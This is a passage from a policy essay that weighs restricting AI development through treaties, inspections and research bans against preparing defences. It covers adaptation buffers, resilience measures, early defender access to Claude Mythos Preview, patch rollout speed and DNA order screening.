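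He lists 28 measures that might help and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful against secret projects. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The chemical weapons treaty allows inspections of any site in a member state at short notice, although no member has ever requested one. At known AI companies, software could scan research code for forbidden methods, and resident auditors could watch the work, as US inspectors have done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

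A secret group would still have trouble using what it invented. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the group would want to test its methods on a big cluster. Inspectors who review the training code on every large cluster could look for unpublished methods. Scher thinks this check would be especially valuable. It would not help if a new method let the group produce a dangerous model on its own chips.

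A ban could also work without catching many people, since most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its current 3-fold rate, a hundredfold cut in training compute would take 42 years instead of about four. The slowdown would probably be smaller than that, because the people who stayed would concentrate on the best ideas.

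AI systems that can do research themselves are a more serious problem. Counting researchers is useful while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, but much less useful if anyone with a good model and some hidden chips can run a hundred artificial researchers. Scher suggests preventing such models from being built, for example by limiting code to 5 percent of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. The code limit would also make models worse at ordinary programming, and he concedes that no test can yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

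### The price of restriction

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose commercial and military secrets to inspectors, and hurt investors. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and question researchers. Scher warns that the tools for verifying a research ban could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

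They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Narrowly written powers and joint control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

The strength of that reply depends on the forecast behind it. People who expect superintelligence soon may accept intrusive inspections to prevent it, but those mainly worried about cheap hacking tools have much less reason to, especially because the draft lets people keep running the open-weight models that can already build browser exploits.

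Nuclear policy suggests how much effort even partial success can take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nonproliferation has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts could at least rely on controlling uranium, but there is no equivalent material to control once a model's weights have been published.

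Restriction also requires nearly everyone to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. A country can prepare for the spread of an ability without waiting for its rivals to agree.

### Using the delay to build defences

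Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued for preparation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She shares the worry of those who support restriction that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, and that enough people would like to try. But she considers preparation more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent those people from getting the ability.

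Toner's central idea is the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a leading company's first demonstration of an ability, when it is usually very expensive, and the point when it becomes cheap enough to spread. *Helen Toner*, an interview with her on The Cognitive Revolution, calls this interval a critical window in which society can adapt. Pilz and colleagues describe the same delay, and Toner treats it as a deadline. Governments can learn from the first demonstration what is coming, and they can use the rate of progress to estimate roughly when.

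Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for *resilience*, which means making attacks less harmful whatever tools the attackers have. One of their examples is a persuasive email. A model asked to write one has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse would either fail to stop the fraud or block honest users. Email providers and web browsers can check the sender and the links, which the model has no access to. These checks work equally well whether the email comes from a closed model, a model on a laptop or a human fraudster.

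*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It can mean preventing a harmful use, blocking the attack or repairing the damage. For example, whatever the size of the model used in a voice-cloning scam, a bank could delay unusual transfers, teach its customers to call relatives back on a known number, and refund the victims.

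### Mythos Preview and the length of a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to Toner's proposal. Under Project Glasswing, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

Defenders had a head start of roughly four to seven months before someone with a rented server could download a model similar to Mythos Preview. The lower figure comes from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, about four months after the head start began. It nearly matched Mythos Preview on known browser flaws but was weaker on long attacks. The upper figure comes from Epoch AI, which measured a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks overall. People with only a home computer probably still can't run anything as good. The plan also depended on OpenAI's filters,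 because GPT-5.5 had already made a similar jump in cyber ability.

How much a few months help defenders depends on how quickly a flaw is fixed once they find it. The software's developers have to write and test a fix, and then the owners of the affected machines have to install it. If half of the machines still at risk get the fix each month, 6 percent remain vulnerable after four months. If it takes six months for half of them to get it, 63 percent are still vulnerable after four months. Web browsers usually update themselves, so they may be near the first case. Hospital equipment and factory controls are more likely to be near the second, or worse.

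The share of affected machines that had the fix by the time GLM-5.3 was available is therefore a better measure of success than the number of flaws found. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3-Flash's $20 attack on Chrome started from this kind of public information. As models like this spread, owners who install fixes slowly could be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

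Deciding which defenders get early access is also hard. Giving it to a few large software companies protects everyone who uses their products, but leaves out the small supplier whose program runs in a hundred local hospitals. It also lets a private company decide whose software is important. The objection about concentrated power still applies in part to preparation, because any head start for defenders requires someone to keep everyone else out.

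### Why biology is harder

A software fix can reach a million machines in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, and people have to agree to take it. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a better model would always help the defender in biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may have the advantage for a time even in fields where defence eventually wins.

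The best response is to stop a biological attack at its physical steps. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences, and governments can control some laboratory equipment. These measures work even if the attacker has an AI model on a laptop that gives perfect advice. In the 2026 laboratory trial, AI models gave novices no clear advantage, which suggests that the physical work is still an obstacle.

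But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders, and screening against a list of known sequences may miss a new one. A trained biologist with a laboratory faces fewer of the obstacles that stopped the novices. If a model could guide such a person to a new pathogen, a few months of preparation wouldn't be nearly enough, and there would be a strong argument for keeping that model's weights closed.

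### Holding back weights while defences catch up

A government can best combine the two approaches by comparing how long a defence will take with how long the capability will take to spread. If browser makers can fix most flaws in three months and open-weight models are four months behind the leading models, preparation may be enough. If better DNA screening takes two years, a four-month lag is too short, and limits on development would have to extend it.

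Delaying the release of weights is the most direct way to do that. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need three years to train an equivalent model independently, even if compute requirements fell 10-fold a year. Most of that time disappears when a large company publishes such a model. Pilz and colleagues recommend letting trusted researchers study the most advanced models under controlled access. Z.ai took a small step in this direction by testing GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing it, although that left little time to fix any problems.

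A delay of this kind is much milder than a ban on research, because it applies to a few well-funded developers and ends when the defences are ready. But it fails if one capable developer in any country refuses to take part. The United States and China would have to agree on at least this delay, and both have companies that gain customers and influence by publishing model weights.

Some measures are useful under either approach. Barnett wants developers to report what their models can do so that governments know when to intervene, and Pilz and colleagues want the same information so that governments know what to prepare for. Whistleblower protection and better security for weights also help with both approaches. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on development, because controls block good uses along with bad ones and become less practical as the number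 of developers grows.

The main disagreement is over efficiency research. The draft treaty would restrict it because it lets more people train dangerous models. People who favor resilience have reason to want more of this research, since defenders need cheap models too. A small water company can't afford to check all its software with a frontier model every night, but it could probably afford to do so with a 27-billion-parameter model.
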